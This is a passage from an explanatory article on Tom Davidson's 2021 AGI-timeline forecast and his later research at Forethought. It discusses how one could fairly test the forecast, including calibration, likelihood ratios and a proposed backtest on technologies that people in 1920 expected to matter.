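Davidson later worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute and is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page lists his articles there from March 2025 onwards. Many are about whether AI will automate AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion", in which progress becomes much faster, including whether shortages of computing power or data would prevent this.

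The list shows that his attention has moved to an intelligence explosion, a mechanism that the 2021 method excludes, since forecasting one requires a view of what AI systems can do. The list does not include a revised prior or a new date for AGI. The shift fits his original advice to begin with the outside view and then examine the details, and it doesn't mean he has rejected the earlier report.

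### What a fair test would look like

Whether AGI arrives by 2036 will not prove Davidson's 8% forecast right or wrong. Events with an 8% probability should happen about one time in twelve, and forecasts of 1% and 30% would also have favoured AGI not arriving. Judging whether a forecaster is well calibrated requires checking that, among many events given an 8% chance, about 8% happen.

Whether AGI arrives by 2036 would still be evidence about which forecasters to trust. If a rival forecast put the probability at 50%, compared with Davidson's 8%, AGI by 2036 would be about six times as likely under the rival forecast, while no AGI by then would be only 1.8 times as likely under Davidson's. AGI by 2036 would therefore be stronger evidence against his method than its absence would be in favor.

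Davidson's proposed test on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important would provide many outcomes at once. Suppose researchers found fifty such technologies, with serious work on each beginning in 1920, and gave each one a first-trial probability of 1/300. The calendar-year rule would predict about seven successes by the end of 1970, ten or eleven by the end of 2000, and twelve or thirteen by the end of 2020.

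Even with fifty cases, anything from about five to sixteen successes by 2000 would be consistent with the rule if the technologies succeeded or failed independently. The true range would be wider, because many of the technologies would have depended on the same advances, such as cheap electronics. The test could show that 1/300 was badly wrong for such goals, but it could not distinguish 1/300 from 1/250.

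It could also test the shape of the forecast, because the rule predicts that successes become rarer with time. If most successes came after 1960, this would suggest that growth in research effort matters more than the number of years, and would favour the versions of the method that count researchers or computing power.

The outcomes of the 1920 test are already known, unlike those in Sempere's experiment on open conjectures. Researchers could limit the effect of hindsight by taking the list from publications from that time and applying one fixed first-trial probability to every entry.
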